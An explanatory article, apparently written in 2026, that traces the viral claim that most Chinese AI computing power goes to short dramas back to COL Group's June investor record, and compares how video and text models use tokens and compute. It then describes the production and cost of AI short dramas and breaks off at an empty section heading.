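# The claim that most Chinese AI computing power goes to short dramas

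## What the company said and how the claim changed

In October 2026 a claim spread through Chinese media and social networks that more than half of China's artificial intelligence (AI) computing power goes to short dramas, the melodramatic serials that people watch on their phones, and only 15% to research and development. A typical headline, from Jiemian News, was *Half of China's AI computing power reportedly makes feel-good dramas, only 15% for R&D*. Zilan Qian, in *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* (2026), translates another as China using half of its compute "to create AI slop". Many versions added an alleged American figure of 58% for coding, research and business automation.

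The claim comes from one passage in a document that COL Group, a Beijing publisher and producer of short dramas, issued for investors in June 2026. The passage was about tokens, the units that AI models process and providers bill for, not computing power. COL attributed 55% of tokens to AI short dramas and all other video generation combined, and 15% to software development. It did not identify the data behind these numbers. ByteDance, which makes the video model Seedance, says video generation uses about 10% of its own computing power. The popular version of the claim is therefore wrong as worded, and COL's original is unproven.

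### Tokens, computing power and short dramas

A token is the unit of data that an AI model processes, and the model's owner usually charges by the token. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) describes tokens as the small units of text that models process; a short English word is about one token. Video models also use tokens, but the number rises with the pixels and frames in the clip, so text tokens and video tokens measure very different things. Token consumption is the number of tokens that models process for users over a given period.

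Computing power, or compute, is the processor work available or used for AI. *AI short dramas are not necessarily "computing swill"* (2026), the technology outlet APPSO's reply to the October claim, separates three things that people mix up when they talk about compute: the capacity of the processors companies have installed, the hours they actually run, and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) they carry out. A token count measures none of these. Converting tokens to operations requires knowing how much work each model does per token, which differs between text, pictures and video.

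Users' token counts cover inference, the computation that runs a finished model to answer a request, but not training, the computation that creates or improves a model. APPSO cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that inference makes up about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, which would leave about a third outside any figure like COL's.

Short dramas, or micro-dramas, are serials "made mainly for phone screens", according to *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026), a Xinhua story carried by Global Times. COL describes them as vertical video with episodes of one to ten minutes. In an AI short drama, a model generates all or most of the pictures, either in a cartoon style or in a lifelike style that imitates filmed actors. The Chinese headlines used the word *shuangju*, "feel-good drama" or more freely "trashy drama", for stories of revenge, sudden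 reversals of fortune and domineering chief executives.

### Investor record no. 2026-004

Companies listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange publish records of what they tell investors. COL's *Investor Relations Activity Record* no. 2026-004 (2026) covers a roadshow in Beijing and conference calls on 1 and 2 June 2026. It lists forty participants, made up of securities firms, fund managers, insurers and other investors, and adds "and others". COL dated the record 3 June. Caixin's *Do AI short dramas account for half of China's token consumption?* (2026) gives 3 June as the date of the meetings, apparently confusing it with the date of the record, and Qian repeats that date.

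COL gave the figures as part of an argument about video models. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and in April OpenAI announced the end of its own video service, Sora. COL told investors that Sora had lacked a commercial use to justify its costs, while short dramas had given Seedance one. It concluded that short dramas had become the main field of application for large models and the "token economy", and cited the shares of token consumption as confirmation.

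COL wrote that "AI short dramas and video generation" rank first in total domestic token consumption, with a share "as high as 55%". "E-commerce and marketing", for which it gives livestream selling and advertising as examples, follow at 24%. Software development accounts for "only 15%", which COL presents as a disappointment given the earlier hopes for vibe coding (having an AI write a program from a description in ordinary language) and the progress of models such as Claude at programming.

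COL describes its source only as industry "call data" (调用数据). A call is a request that a user's software sends to a model. COL does not say who collected the data, over what period, from which platforms and models, or how anyone assigned a call to a use. The phrase "industry survey data" has also circulated as the stated source. It appears in a story by the news site The Paper, which Eastmoney reprinted as *Doubao responds to "more than half of domestic computing power makes feel-good dramas"* (2026). COL mentions no survey, but The Paper printed 调研 (survey) where COL had written 调用 (call), which makes the data sound as if it came from a study.

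The missing method is a serious gap because the quantity is very hard to measure. APPSO points out that a national breakdown would need complete call records from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the other platforms. Even those records would not show whether a ten-second clip made by a video model went into a drama, an advertisement or a game, unless the customer labeled it or the platform guessed from the account. Platforms can therefore count the clips they generate but only estimate how many go into short dramas, which may be why COL's largest category combines short dramas with video generation in general.

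The three shares add up to 94%, which leaves 6% for everything else, including chatbots, search, translation, office work and education. That could be right if video dominates the count, or the data may have come from a narrower group, such as business customers of a few cloud platforms. COL's categories also overlap. Elsewhere in the same record, it tells investors that short dramas are becoming basic equipment for online selling and brand marketing, so a dramatised advertisement could fall under either the 55% or the 24%. COL also doesn't define "domestic". It mentions Claude, an American model, but doesn't say whether a Chinese programmer's use of a foreign model counts.

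COL also concludes that short dramas and video consume more than twice as many tokens as software development. This is true but understates the difference, since the ratio in its own figures is 3.7 to 1. "More than twice" would fit the comparison with e-commerce, where the ratio is 2.3 to 1. This may just be loose drafting, but it does not suggest that anyone worked closely with the underlying data.

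### What COL stood to gain

COL Group (also ChineseAll, 中文在线) started in 2000 as a digital publisher and listed on Shenzhen's ChiNext board in January 2015. According to its draft Hong Kong listing document, it holds more than 5.6 million works, mostly web novels, and turns some of them into audiobooks, comics, animation and short dramas. In the first nine months of 2025, short dramas and other products derived from its stories brought in 474 million yuan, 62.9% more than a year earlier. These products made up 46.9% of revenue, compared with 47.5% for web literature.

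COL's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that revenue rose 43% to 1.66 billion yuan, while the net loss widened from 243 million to 671 million. COL blamed the loss on early-stage investment in overseas short dramas and AI. The chairman's letter in the report presents the application to list in Hong Kong as a change of identity, from "the first digital publishing stock" to an "AI-driven digital entertainment platform". Two months later, COL was explaining to fund managers why this spending would pay off, and a statistic that put AI short dramas at the top of China's token economy suited that purpose.

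In the June record, COL also reported a capacity of about 150 AI dramas a month and expected to reach an annual rate of 3,000, or 250 a month, by the end of 2026. It repeated the target in record no. 2026-005, which covers meetings in mid-July. There it described an "AI short drama factory" that would choose the story, adapt it, generate the video, publish and advertise it, and learn from viewers' reactions. The same document offers COL's data to model developers for training, which gives the company a further interest as a supplier.

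COL presented the cost of tokens to investors as an advantage. It said high token bills make it hard for small teams to afford top-quality work, so companies that use tokens on a larger scale build a barrier against the rest. The same record opens with the opposite emphasis, that studios of a few people can now make a drama by themselves. COL reconciles the two by saying that entry is easy but the commercial ceiling is very high. Asked how token use affected profit, COL answered that its consumption was climbing fast, with average weekly calls up more than 20% on the previous period, and described its business as the "deep processing" of tokens into products for export. An investor who accepts this reasoning will see a large share of national token consumption as good news for COL.

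By the end of July, COL's claim had changed slightly. In record no. 2026-006, it told investors that AI short dramas and interactive games were "gradually becoming" the next source of surging demand for tokens and computing power. In June it had said short dramas were "absolutely" the largest use already. Both statements can be true if a large use is about to become much larger, but both promoted the same business.

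The 55% figure could be true even though COL has an interest in it. COL says it was one of the first customers of Seedance 2.0, and a bulk buyer of video generation may well hear from its supplier how demand is divided. If the figure came from something like this, it might describe one platform's customers fairly well but the country poorly. COL has given outsiders no way to tell whether it did.

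### From a June remark to an autumn headline

The figures took more than four months to become a national topic. The earliest October version found is Sanyan Caijing's *55% of tokens flow to AI short dramas* (2026), posted on the portal Ifeng on 13 October. It discusses a chart already in circulation, which gave COL's three shares and added "other, 6%" to bring the total to 100%. Internet users had by then compared the chart with the supposed American figure and concluded that the Chinese had once again turned gunpowder into fireworks.

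Qian traces that line to the writer Lu Xun, who complained in 1933 that foreigners used gunpowder for bullets while China used it for firecrackers to worship the gods. The comparison draws on an old worry about falling behind in technology, which probably did more to spread the number than anything in COL's record.

Sanyan Caijing's post already shifts the claim from tokens to computing power. COL had called short dramas the largest use of *tokens*, but the post reports COL as saying they are the largest use of *computing power*, and then gives the token shares as proof. A few paragraphs later, the same author objects that text and video tokens differ greatly in scale, and that 55% of tokens does not mean half of the country's AI resources. Headlines repeated the error without this correction. Jiemian's story opens by referring to "more than half of domestic computing power makes feel-good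 dramas" as a topic people were already discussing, and its headline has "half of AI computing power", although the body of the text still refers to tokens.

The copy of Jiemian's story on the financial site Wallstreetcn is marked 21:28 but has no date. Kuai Keji's *Half of China's AI computing power reportedly makes feel-good dramas!* (2026) repeated most of the story's key sentences word for word at 06:27 on 16 October, crediting unnamed media, so Jiemian probably published its story by the evening of 15 October.

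COL itself left out "and video generation" in the heading above its figures in the June record, which reads "AI short dramas become the largest token consumption scenario". The headlines of Sanyan Caijing, Jiemian and Kuai Keji also omit it, though all three articles give the full category further down. Someone who reads only the headline would count all AI-generated video in China as short dramas, including advertisements, game clips and holiday videos.

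Jiemian also changed the description of the 15%. COL had written 软件开发, software development, but Jiemian wrote that the share "truly used for R&D" was only 15%. Chinese technology companies commonly use the word for R&D, 研发, to cover the programmers who build products, so the change may have looked harmless to an editor. However, the term suggests laboratories to a general reader. Jiemian's next sentence uses the original term, comparing short dramas with software development, and Jiemian does not explain the switch. Zhujiang News's *COL discloses that 55% of domestic AI token consumption goes to short dramas and video generation* (2026), published at 11:24 on 16 October, reduced the matter to one sentence and attributed the R&D wording directly to COL.

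On 11 November the business site TMTPost published a contributor's article, *China burns 55% of its tokens on short dramas, the US 58% on code*, that expanded the category further. The article warns readers against both numbers and explains that tokens are not computing power, but it also says that in COL's record the 15% stands for "technical R&D, code development, model iteration" and other core productive uses. COL's record contains no such list. "Model iteration" is especially misleading because improving a model involves training, which is not counted in the tokens that users consume.

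In another version of the claim, the 15% goes to "fundamental research". English-language searches found no November 2026 article with that wording, but they did not cover Chinese phrasings, so a Chinese original may exist. COL's text does not mention science, universities or research institutes, so it provides no basis for the phrase.

Sanyan Caijing had mentioned June, but Jiemian and Kuai Keji cited "an investor relations activity record" without a date and added newer statistics, in Jiemian's case model usage for 5 to 11 October. This made a June sales argument, based on data from an unstated earlier period, read like a current measurement. The source also became less clear. In a careful rebuttal on 25 October, APPSO described the document as a months-old PDF from "a certain consulting company", which sounds more neutral than a drama producer.

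Several outlets used wording closer to the original. On 19 October The Paper quoted the passage at length, including the slip over "survey", along with ByteDance's denial, and Caixin identified COL as the source. Caixin added that the market lacked credible third-party data on how China's token consumption divides between uses. On 28 October the Global Times editorial *Are AI-generated short dramas a waste of computing power?* (2026) stated the figures as shares of token consumption and kept "software development" as the label for the 15%.

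### The CAICT report

One remaining source appears to confirm COL's figure. At the end of September, the cloud computing institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a *Token Economy Development Research Report (2026)*. Qian, citing Caixin, quotes a sentence from it: "AI short dramas account for 55% of token consumption across the entire industry." This would be serious support for COL's figure if CAICT had measured the share itself.

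The evidence suggests that CAICT took its figure from COL. TMTPost's contributor credits *Shanghai Securities News* with tracing the number from COL's record to July material by media analysts at Zhongtai, a securities firm, and from there to CAICT. TMTPost's account of this tracing is second-hand, and it notes that the main text of Zhongtai's report did not contain the share, so the evidence for the Zhongtai link is weak. The wording of CAICT's claim also suggests copying. CAICT's 55% is for AI short dramas alone, whereas COL's is for short dramas and all video generation. Two separate measurements would be unlikely to give the same percentage for a category and for one part of it, but someone copying COL's figure could have shortened the label.

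CAICT did not emphasize the figure when it presented the report. The summary in Securities Times's *CAICT's cloud computing institute publishes the Token Economy Development Research Report (2026)*, from 30 September, is about tokens as a unit that companies can measure, trade and move between applications, and does not mention short dramas. Qian found that by 30 October the report was no longer on CAICT's website. CAICT's reason is unknown, and the removal alone does not show that the institute had withdrawn the figure. On 11 November, TMTPost's contributor still used several other numbers from the report, including an estimate of how many tokens a single episode consumes.

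## How video generation uses tokens and computing power

Video's share of computing power may differ from COL's 55% of tokens, depending on how much work a model does for each token. A video token corresponds roughly to one small block of the finished clip, and the model usually reworks every block dozens of times. A calculation for an open model from Alibaba gives about 90 times as much arithmetic per video token as per text token. But ByteDance has cut the work in its own video models so heavily that one of their tokens may take only a few times as much arithmetic as a text token, or even less than a text token. If the 55% were right, video's share of computing power could therefore be far higher, but it could also be lower.

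### From noise to a clip

Most current video models are diffusion transformers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains. A transformer is a kind of neural network also used in chatbots.

A five-second clip at 720p (1,280 × 720 pixels) and 24 frames per second contains about 110 million pixels, too many for a large model to handle one by one. Developers therefore train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress video and restore it. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its openly released video models, describes one that shrinks a clip by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width. The main model then combines the compressed output in two-by-two groups. Each resulting block represents an area of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames, or 1,024 pixels. Researchers call these blocks tokens too, but they are different from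 the tokens that providers bill for.

To make a new clip, the software fills a grid of blocks with noise. The model takes the whole grid and the user's request as input and predicts how each block should change. It learned to do this from mixtures of real video and noise. In Wan's notation, a mixture is xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, where x₁ is the real clip, x₀ is noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The model learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from noise to video. When generating, it starts at t = 0, moves a short way in the predicted direction, and predicts again from there. Each round is one pass. After the last pass, the autoencoder turns the blocks back into pixels.

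In every pass, Wan compares each block with every other block in the clip, including those from earlier and later frames. This mechanism, called attention, helps keep a face or a room the same from one second to the next. It takes a lot of computing power because doubling the number of blocks quadruples the number of comparisons. According to *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention* (2025), a five-second 720p clip in the open model HunyuanVideo has 115,000 blocks, and attention accounts for most of the computing needed to generate it.

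*Sol Video Inference Engine* (2026), by Nvidia's SANA team, puts the usual number of passes for high-quality video at 30 to 50. *NOVA* (2026), a November paper on speeding up attention, uses 40 or 50 for all five of the open models it profiles at about 720p. Many models also run twice in each pass, once with the user's request and once without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the request more closely. With this technique, called guidance, 40 passes mean 80 runs of the model over every block.

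A chatbot instead writes one token at a time, and each new token goes through the model once. The model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 token-sized computations, plus those needed to read the question, compared with about 5.8 million for a clip of 72,000 blocks that goes through the model 80 times.

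### How ByteDance counts tokens

ByteDance's customers do not pay for each of those runs. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, a reseller's guide, gives the rule that ByteDance's own cloud services use to estimate the tokens in a Seedance video:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

Segmind's *Seedance Pricing Comparison* gives the same rule and a frame rate of 24 frames per second. For a five-second 720p clip, that works out to 1,280 × 720 × 24 × 5 ÷ 1,024 = 108,000 tokens. Qian compares a clip of this size to the length of about 200 chatbot answers. One second of video takes about 9,600 tokens at 480p, 21,600 at 720p and 48,600 at 1080p (1,920 × 1,080 pixels).

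The rule fits the prices that ByteDance's cloud company, Volcengine, published for Seedance 2.0. Based on those prices, TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026) reports that a 15-second video uses about 308,880 tokens. The rule gives exactly that number for a frame of 1,248 × 704 pixels, slightly smaller than standard 720p.

ByteDance's report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists only 480p and 720p as native output sizes. A studio that delivers a drama in 1080p may therefore have generated it at 720p and enlarged it, using less than half the tokens that generating it at 1080p would take. But Atlas Cloud's version of the rule also counts the length of any video the customer supplies, so turning one five-second clip into another counts as ten seconds, or 216,000 tokens at 720p.

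The 1,024 in the rule is also the number of pixels in a block. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on the first version, describes an autoencoder that compresses video by a factor of four in time and 16 in both height and width, so its blocks are the same size as Wan's. A billed token is therefore about one block of the finished clip, and the token count stays the same however many passes the model makes to generate it.

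Seedance Pro and Pro Fast both use 108,000 tokens for the five-second clip, but Segmind charges $2.50 per million tokens for Pro and $1 for Pro Fast. Price is only a rough guide to how much computing a model does, but a difference this large suggests that the two models use different amounts of computing power per token.

### The Nvidia test

The best-known figure for this repeated work in the October debate came from APPSO, which cited an Nvidia test. In that test, a five-second 720p clip required about 40 rounds of computation on about 72,000 space-time tokens (blocks of video). APPSO reports the result second-hand and does not name the model or the publication.

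The numbers do fit Wan 2.2, though, so Nvidia probably tested that model or a very similar one. A 720p frame holds 80 × 45 = 3,600 blocks, and each layer of blocks covers four frames. Wan's developers trained it on five-second clips at 16 frames per second, which makes 80 frames, 20 layers and exactly 72,000 blocks. (Wan actually generates 81 frames and gives the first one its own layer, for a total of 75,600 blocks.) *NOVA* lists 40 passes as the setting for Wan 2.2.

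The difference in frame rate also explains why five seconds of video can be 72,000 blocks in Nvidia's test and 108,000 tokens on a ByteDance bill. ByteDance's rule gives 72,000 tokens at 16 frames per second and 108,000 at 24.

### How much arithmetic goes into one token

The Nvidia figures allow an estimate of the arithmetic needed to generate a clip. The calculation below assumes that the model was the version of Wan with 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It also assumes 40 layers with a width of 5,120, and counts two runs of the model per pass for guidance.

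Each run uses computing power in two main ways. Passing every block through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × parameters × blocks operations in total. Attention adds 4 × blocks² × width × layers operations, a formula from *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025), a study of open video models. The second column of results repeats the calculation at Seedance's frame rate.

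| | 16 frames per second | 24 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, and tokens under ByteDance's rule | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| Parameter work per run | 2.0 quadrillion operations | 3.0 quadrillion |
| Attention per run | 4.2 quadrillion | 9.6 quadrillion |
| Runs (40 passes × 2) | 80 | 80 |
| Whole clip | about 500 quadrillion | about 1,000 quadrillion |
| Per token | 7.0 trillion | 9.3 trillion |

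Attention accounts for about two thirds of the computation at 16 frames per second and three quarters at 24. Because of attention, 50% more blocks double the computation for a clip but raise the bill by only 50%. Longer clips and higher resolutions also increase computation faster than the bill, unless the model limits which blocks it compares.

Measured running times support the estimate. Delavande and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter Wan model on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. Generating an 81-frame 720p clip with 50 passes took 1,875 seconds. In their experiments with a smaller Wan model, the processor reached about 46% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If it reached the same percentage with the larger model, the clip took about 850 quadrillion operations. The formulas above give 680 quadrillion for the same settings, about a fifth less.

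A text model needs about two operations per active parameter to process each token. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large text models are only a fraction of the total. With an assumed 40 billion active parameters, a text model needs about 80 billion operations per token. The 7 trillion operations for a video token are 87 times as many.

Seedance 1.0 rewrites users' requests with a text model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which is the same size as Wan. The text model takes 28 billion operations per token, and Wan takes about 250 times as many per video token. The difference comes from Wan's 80 runs and from attention, which roughly triples the work of each run.

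### Why the gap varies

The figure of 87 depends heavily on which models are compared. It falls to 35 against a text model with 100 billion active parameters. Video models vary just as much in size. The three in Nvidia's *Sol Video Inference Engine* have 2 billion, 22 billion and 64 billion parameters.

The number of passes matters even more, because developers are cutting it quickly. *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026) tested a small Wan model with fewer passes and no other change. Running time fell in proportion, but the score on VBench, a test of video quality, dropped from 83.1% at 40 passes to 81.6% at 20 and 75.7% at 10. Distillation, which trains a model further so that it can take larger steps, can avoid much of this loss. *Video DeltaNet* (2026) describes an eight-pass model, and its developers judge its pictures to be about as good as those of the 50-pass original. Baseten, which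 runs AI models for customers, cut Wan 2.2 to four passes and its generation time from over 120 seconds to about six, though it warns of more visual errors, especially in fast action.

With four passes and no guidance, the 14-billion-parameter Wan would need about 350 billion operations per token, a little over four times as many as the 40-billion-parameter text model. Other techniques can reduce computation further. Nvidia's SANA team made three models two to three times faster without retraining them, partly by reusing results from one pass in the next and skipping comparisons that matter little. *SANA-Video* (2025) replaces ordinary attention with a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. In its developers' tests, it was 16 times faster than small models of similar quality.

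ByteDance uses several of these methods. Seedance 1.0 first makes a 480p video, which a second model enlarges to 720p or 1080p. Some of Seedance's layers compare blocks only within a frame, and others compare them over time within limited windows. Distillation and better engineering made the system more than ten times faster. ByteDance reports that Seedance generates five seconds of 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on Nvidia's L20, a much weaker processor than the H100.

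That time sets a rough ceiling on the number of operations per token. An L20 can do at most about 240 trillion operations per second at low (8-bit) precision, or about 10 quadrillion in 41.4 seconds. The clip counts as 243,000 tokens, so one processor could have done no more than 41 billion operations per token, half what the 40-billion-parameter text model needs. The abstract gives the type of processor but not the number. With eight processors, the ceiling would be 326 billion, about four times what the text model needs. Either way, Seedance 1.0 is far below the factor of 87 for Wan.

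Its successors probably use more computing power. ByteDance calls the design of Seedance 2.0 "large-scale", and the model generates sound along with the picture. Volcengine charges 46 yuan ($6.40) per million tokens for Seedance 2.0 when the customer supplies no video, while Segmind lists Seedance Pro at $2.50. The higher price may reflect more computing, a larger profit margin or both.

The computing power needed per text token also varies, especially with AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. A coding agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 steps the agent has sent about 5 million tokens, only 100,000 of them new. A provider can skip most of the work on the repeated tokens if it has stored its results from earlier steps, which is called caching. If the token count includes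 all 5 million, the average computing power per text token looks very low, and the gap between video and text widens.

Long conversations also increase the computation needed for each new token, because the model has to compare it with all the earlier ones. In a text model with Wan's number of layers and width, 100,000 tokens of conversation would add about 82 billion operations per new token, almost three times the basic computation for a 14-billion-parameter model. Caching does not remove this work, although many newer text models use forms of attention that require less computation. In the coding example, caching saves much more computation than these comparisons add.

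The number of operations also differs from the number of processor hours. *Video Generation Models*, a chapter of Baseten's handbook, explains that video generation is limited by how fast the processor does arithmetic, so processing several requests together, or batching, helps little. Text generation depends more on batching, because the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token, and one fetch can serve several users. With small batches, the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. If a text service reached only 10% of the processor's peak speed and a video service reached 46%, the factor of 87 in operations would shrink to 19 in processor hours.

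Retakes, by contrast, leave the gap unchanged, because each discarded clip adds to the tokens and the computing alike.

### What a 55% token share could mean

Suppose video accounts for 55% of tokens, text accounts for the other 45%, and a video token takes *r* times as much computing as a text token. Video's share of computing is then 0.55*r* ÷ (0.55*r* + 0.45).

| Operations per video token, relative to the 40-billion-parameter text model | Where the figure comes from | Video's share of computing |
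|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Seedance 1.0, ceiling for one L20 | 38% |
| 1 | Equal cost | 55% |
| 4 | Seedance 1.0, ceiling for eight L20s | 83% |
| 87 | Wan with 40 passes and guidance | 99% |

None of these rows is an estimate for China. The 99% figure would require everyone to generate video using one of the most compute-intensive methods available, which providers with large processor bills would want to avoid. The range shows that a token share is a very poor guide to computing power without details of the models behind it.

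Critics of the October headlines often made this point, but usually to suggest that the headlines exaggerated. Xu Xiaoke, a professor at Beijing Normal University, argued in *Guangming Daily* that tokens are a billing unit and are not equivalent to computing power. Xu noted that one second of 1080p video can use 40,000 to 50,000 tokens (ByteDance's rule gives 48,600), while programming and scientific work mostly use text and need far fewer tokens per request.

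This is a good objection to the word "half", and video does produce enormous token counts. But a large count would exaggerate video's use of computing power only if each video token took less computing power to process than a text token. That is possible for a heavily optimised model such as Seedance 1.0, but in a standard open model each video token takes far more. Huang Ying, an executive at Runjian, which runs computing centres for AI services, disagreed with most critics. In remarks that Qian quotes from *World Journal*, Huang said that image and video generation use far more computing power than text. Xu shows that the headline had no basis, but gives no reason to think that video's true share of computing power is below 55%.

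## How AI short dramas are made and how many there are

A studio that makes AI short dramas usually generates each shot several times before getting a usable version, and it pays for the tokens in every attempt. According to China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), about 550,000 short dramas came out in the first ten months of 2026, more than 94% of them AI dramas. Only about one short drama in 200 became a hit. Unwatched dramas also take tokens to make, so the industry's token use depends on how much video it generates, including discarded video, and hardly at all on how many people watch.

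### From script to release

Hangzhou Net's *Learning to "draw cards" from a card drawer* (2026) describes the work at Huiyuan, a Hangzhou studio that used to make films for cinemas. The work starts with a script, which Huiyuan's script team picks from those its partners offer, because the studio doesn't trust AI to judge a story. Other companies use text models for some of the writing. Zhu Xiaoran, a screenwriter interviewed in Leiphone's *1,500 AI short dramas a day* (2026), delivered four scripts in the busiest month of early 2026, after managers decided that AI tools should speed up the work. Zhu thought AI-assisted scripts rarely deserved more than 80 out of 100, but said the boss preferred four of those to one perfect script.

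This stage needs few tokens compared with video. Xinhua's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* reports that the production company Huace has a model that assesses whether a novel of 1.2 million Chinese characters would adapt well. Reading such a novel takes very roughly a million tokens. One minute of 720p video takes 1.3 million tokens under ByteDance's billing rule, even if every clip is usable at the first attempt.

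Huiyuan's director then turns the script into a storyboard, a shot-by-shot plan of where the characters stand, how the camera moves and what mood each shot should have. Another team uses image models to make reference pictures of the characters, sets and props. If the story has a teahouse, the team decides at this stage what its tables and chairs look like, so that the teahouse looks the same in every episode. A well-made cartoon drama can need several hundred of these pictures, according to Hangzhou Daily's *Beyond the "one-click generation" myth* (2026).

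The storyboard and pictures go to workers called card drawers (抽卡师), who write the prompts for each shot. They generate still pictures, choose some, and animate those with a video model. At Yuhuan Xingchen, the studio Hangzhou Daily visited, a five-second clip took about two minutes to generate. AI dubbing can supply the voices, or a video model such as Seedance 2.0 can generate them itself.

Editors leave out clips with visible mistakes when they make a rough cut, then refine the pacing and pictures. Zhejiang Online's *Inside Hangzhou's AI cartoon drama "super factory"* (2026) describes teams of six or seven at another studio, Juhui. Each team has a leader who also directs, two editors and several card drawers, and finishes a drama in ten to fifteen days. Juhui's chief executive estimates that people still do 80% of the work, much of it correcting the models' mistakes.

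Once the platform or the authorities approve the drama, the producer or a promotion company pays to advertise it. Zhu told Leiphone that a drama that hasn't taken off within three days never will, because producers then move their advertising money to the next one.

### Drawing cards

Workers call repeated generation "drawing cards" (抽卡), after the random draws in mobile games. A video model starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a different clip each time. A prompt can also produce something its writer didn't intend. A card drawer at Huiyuan found that asking for a character whose eyes had reddened produced frightening scarlet eyes. The prompt that worked was nearly 40 Chinese characters long and included instructions not to make the whole eye red or add flashes of red light.

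Hangzhou Net's reporter tried to produce one ordinary shot, in which the heroine watches an elderly couple chatting in a watch shop. The first attempt gave the heroine the old woman's dress. The second put the heroine outside the shop window, and the third showed the old woman smiling with her mouth shut instead of chatting. Later versions had washed-out light or joined the couple's hands. Each shot also has to match the shots around it, so a good-looking clip is useless if the heroine's face has changed since the previous one.

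Reports vary widely on how many attempts a usable shot takes. The table includes an estimate from *160 million plays earn 390,000 yuan* (2026), a DoNews trade column on the economics of AI dramas.

| Source | Circumstances | Attempts per usable shot |
|---|---|---|
| Huiyuan, in Hangzhou Net | Ordinary shots | 3 to 8 |
| Huiyuan | Demanding shots | More than 10, sometimes dozens |
| Huiyuan | With its own standard workflow | 2 to 3 |
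| Yuhuan Xingchen, in Hangzhou Daily | Without detailed human guidance | More than 5 (under 20% usable) |
| Yuhuan Xingchen | With a picture library and prompt templates | Fewer than 1.25 (over 80% usable) |
| A director, in Leiphone | Experienced staff | 2 to 3 |
| A director, in Leiphone | Staff who redo a lot of work | 7 to 8 |
| DoNews | Five-second shots with movement | 7 to 8 |

The lowest figures come from studios describing the benefits of their own methods, so they are probably not typical. DoNews also gives inconsistent figures: it reports seven or eight attempts per usable shot, but says that studios discard 70% to 80% of clips, which would mean 3.3 to 5 attempts.

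A retake ratio is the seconds of video generated for each second kept, and none of these figures measures exactly that. Editors may use only three seconds of a five-second clip, which would make the true ratio higher than the number of attempts. But some of the attempts may be still pictures, which take much less computing power than video.

China Newsweek's *Over half of domestic computing power makes feel-good dramas? Doubao responds* (2026) quotes a September CAICT report as saying that a 90-second AI episode can consume 5 to 10 million tokens, which allows a rough check of the table. Under ByteDance's rule, 90 seconds of finished video at 720p come to 1.9 million tokens. If nearly all the tokens went to video, the studio generated 2.6 to 5.1 seconds for each second it kept, which fits the middle of the table. At 1080p, the same number of tokens would cover only 1.1 to 2.3 seconds for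 each second kept.

COL told investors that lifelike dramas usually consume two to three times as many tokens as cartoon ones, because they need 1080p pictures and have stricter requirements for frames, while cartoons use 720p. Resolution explains most of this difference, since a 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame. Any estimate of the industry's token use therefore depends heavily on the mix of the two styles.

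Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, gave another success rate at a Beijing conference in November. According to Xinhua, he said Kunlun's success rate in turning a batch of 100 AI-generated clips into one good drama had never exceeded 20%, even with the best video models. He blamed badly organised production, not the models. Taken literally, the figure means that at least four out of five batches failed to produce a good drama, so it can't be converted into a retake ratio. Twenty usable clips in every 100 would be close to Yuhuan Xingchen's figure for unguided work, but that is a different measure.

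### What a minute costs

The most detailed cost figures for a single series are for *Guixu*, a science-fiction drama released in May 2026 and made by one person without formal film training. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports that its computing cost about 2,000 yuan ($300) per finished minute. The 12 episodes run about eight minutes each, so computing cost about 192,000 yuan in total, nearly all of the reported investment of roughly 200,000 yuan. That investment apparently doesn't include the creator's own time.

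At Volcengine's price for Seedance 2.0, generating one minute of 720p video once costs about 60 yuan. At that price, the *Guixu* budget would have paid for about 33 minutes of video for every minute kept. Xinhua does not say which models or settings the creator used, and they may have been more expensive, but the creator clearly did not just use first attempts.

Most reported costs are lower:

| Production and date | Reported cost | Per finished minute |
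|---|---|---|
| *Guixu*, May 2026 | About 2,000 yuan of computing per minute | About 2,000 yuan |
| First six episodes of a Zhengzhou producer's cartoon drama, reported November 2026 | 10,000 yuan of computing | Nearly 800 yuan |
| A Yan, an online creator who began in April 2026 | 1,000 to 2,000 yuan per three-minute episode | 330 to 670 yuan |
| CAICT's 90-second episode, September 2026, at Seedance 2.0's price | 5 to 10 million tokens, or 230 to 460 yuan | 150 to 310 yuan |

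The Zhengzhou case comes from an interview in the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, as reported by DoNews. The producer had agreed to make 180 minutes for 400 yuan a minute, half of what the computing alone turned out to cost. A Yan's costs are from Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026). The last row combines CAICT's token count with ByteDance's price and assumes that all the tokens are for video.

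Another figure, "a few hundred yuan" per minute, comes from a Global Times article that could not be found, so the figure's date and scope are unclear. The figure is plausible for an ordinary production, since A Yan's costs and the CAICT calculation both fall in that range.

The cost of making a drama includes wages and scripts as well as computing. Zhu told Leiphone that 50,000 yuan is now enough to make an AI drama, with several thousand to 10,000 going to the writer and 20,000 to 40,000 to production. A roughly made live-action drama costs 300,000 to 400,000 yuan. The savings are large enough to explain why so many people entered the business, even though hardly anyone watches most AI dramas.

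### Counting the titles

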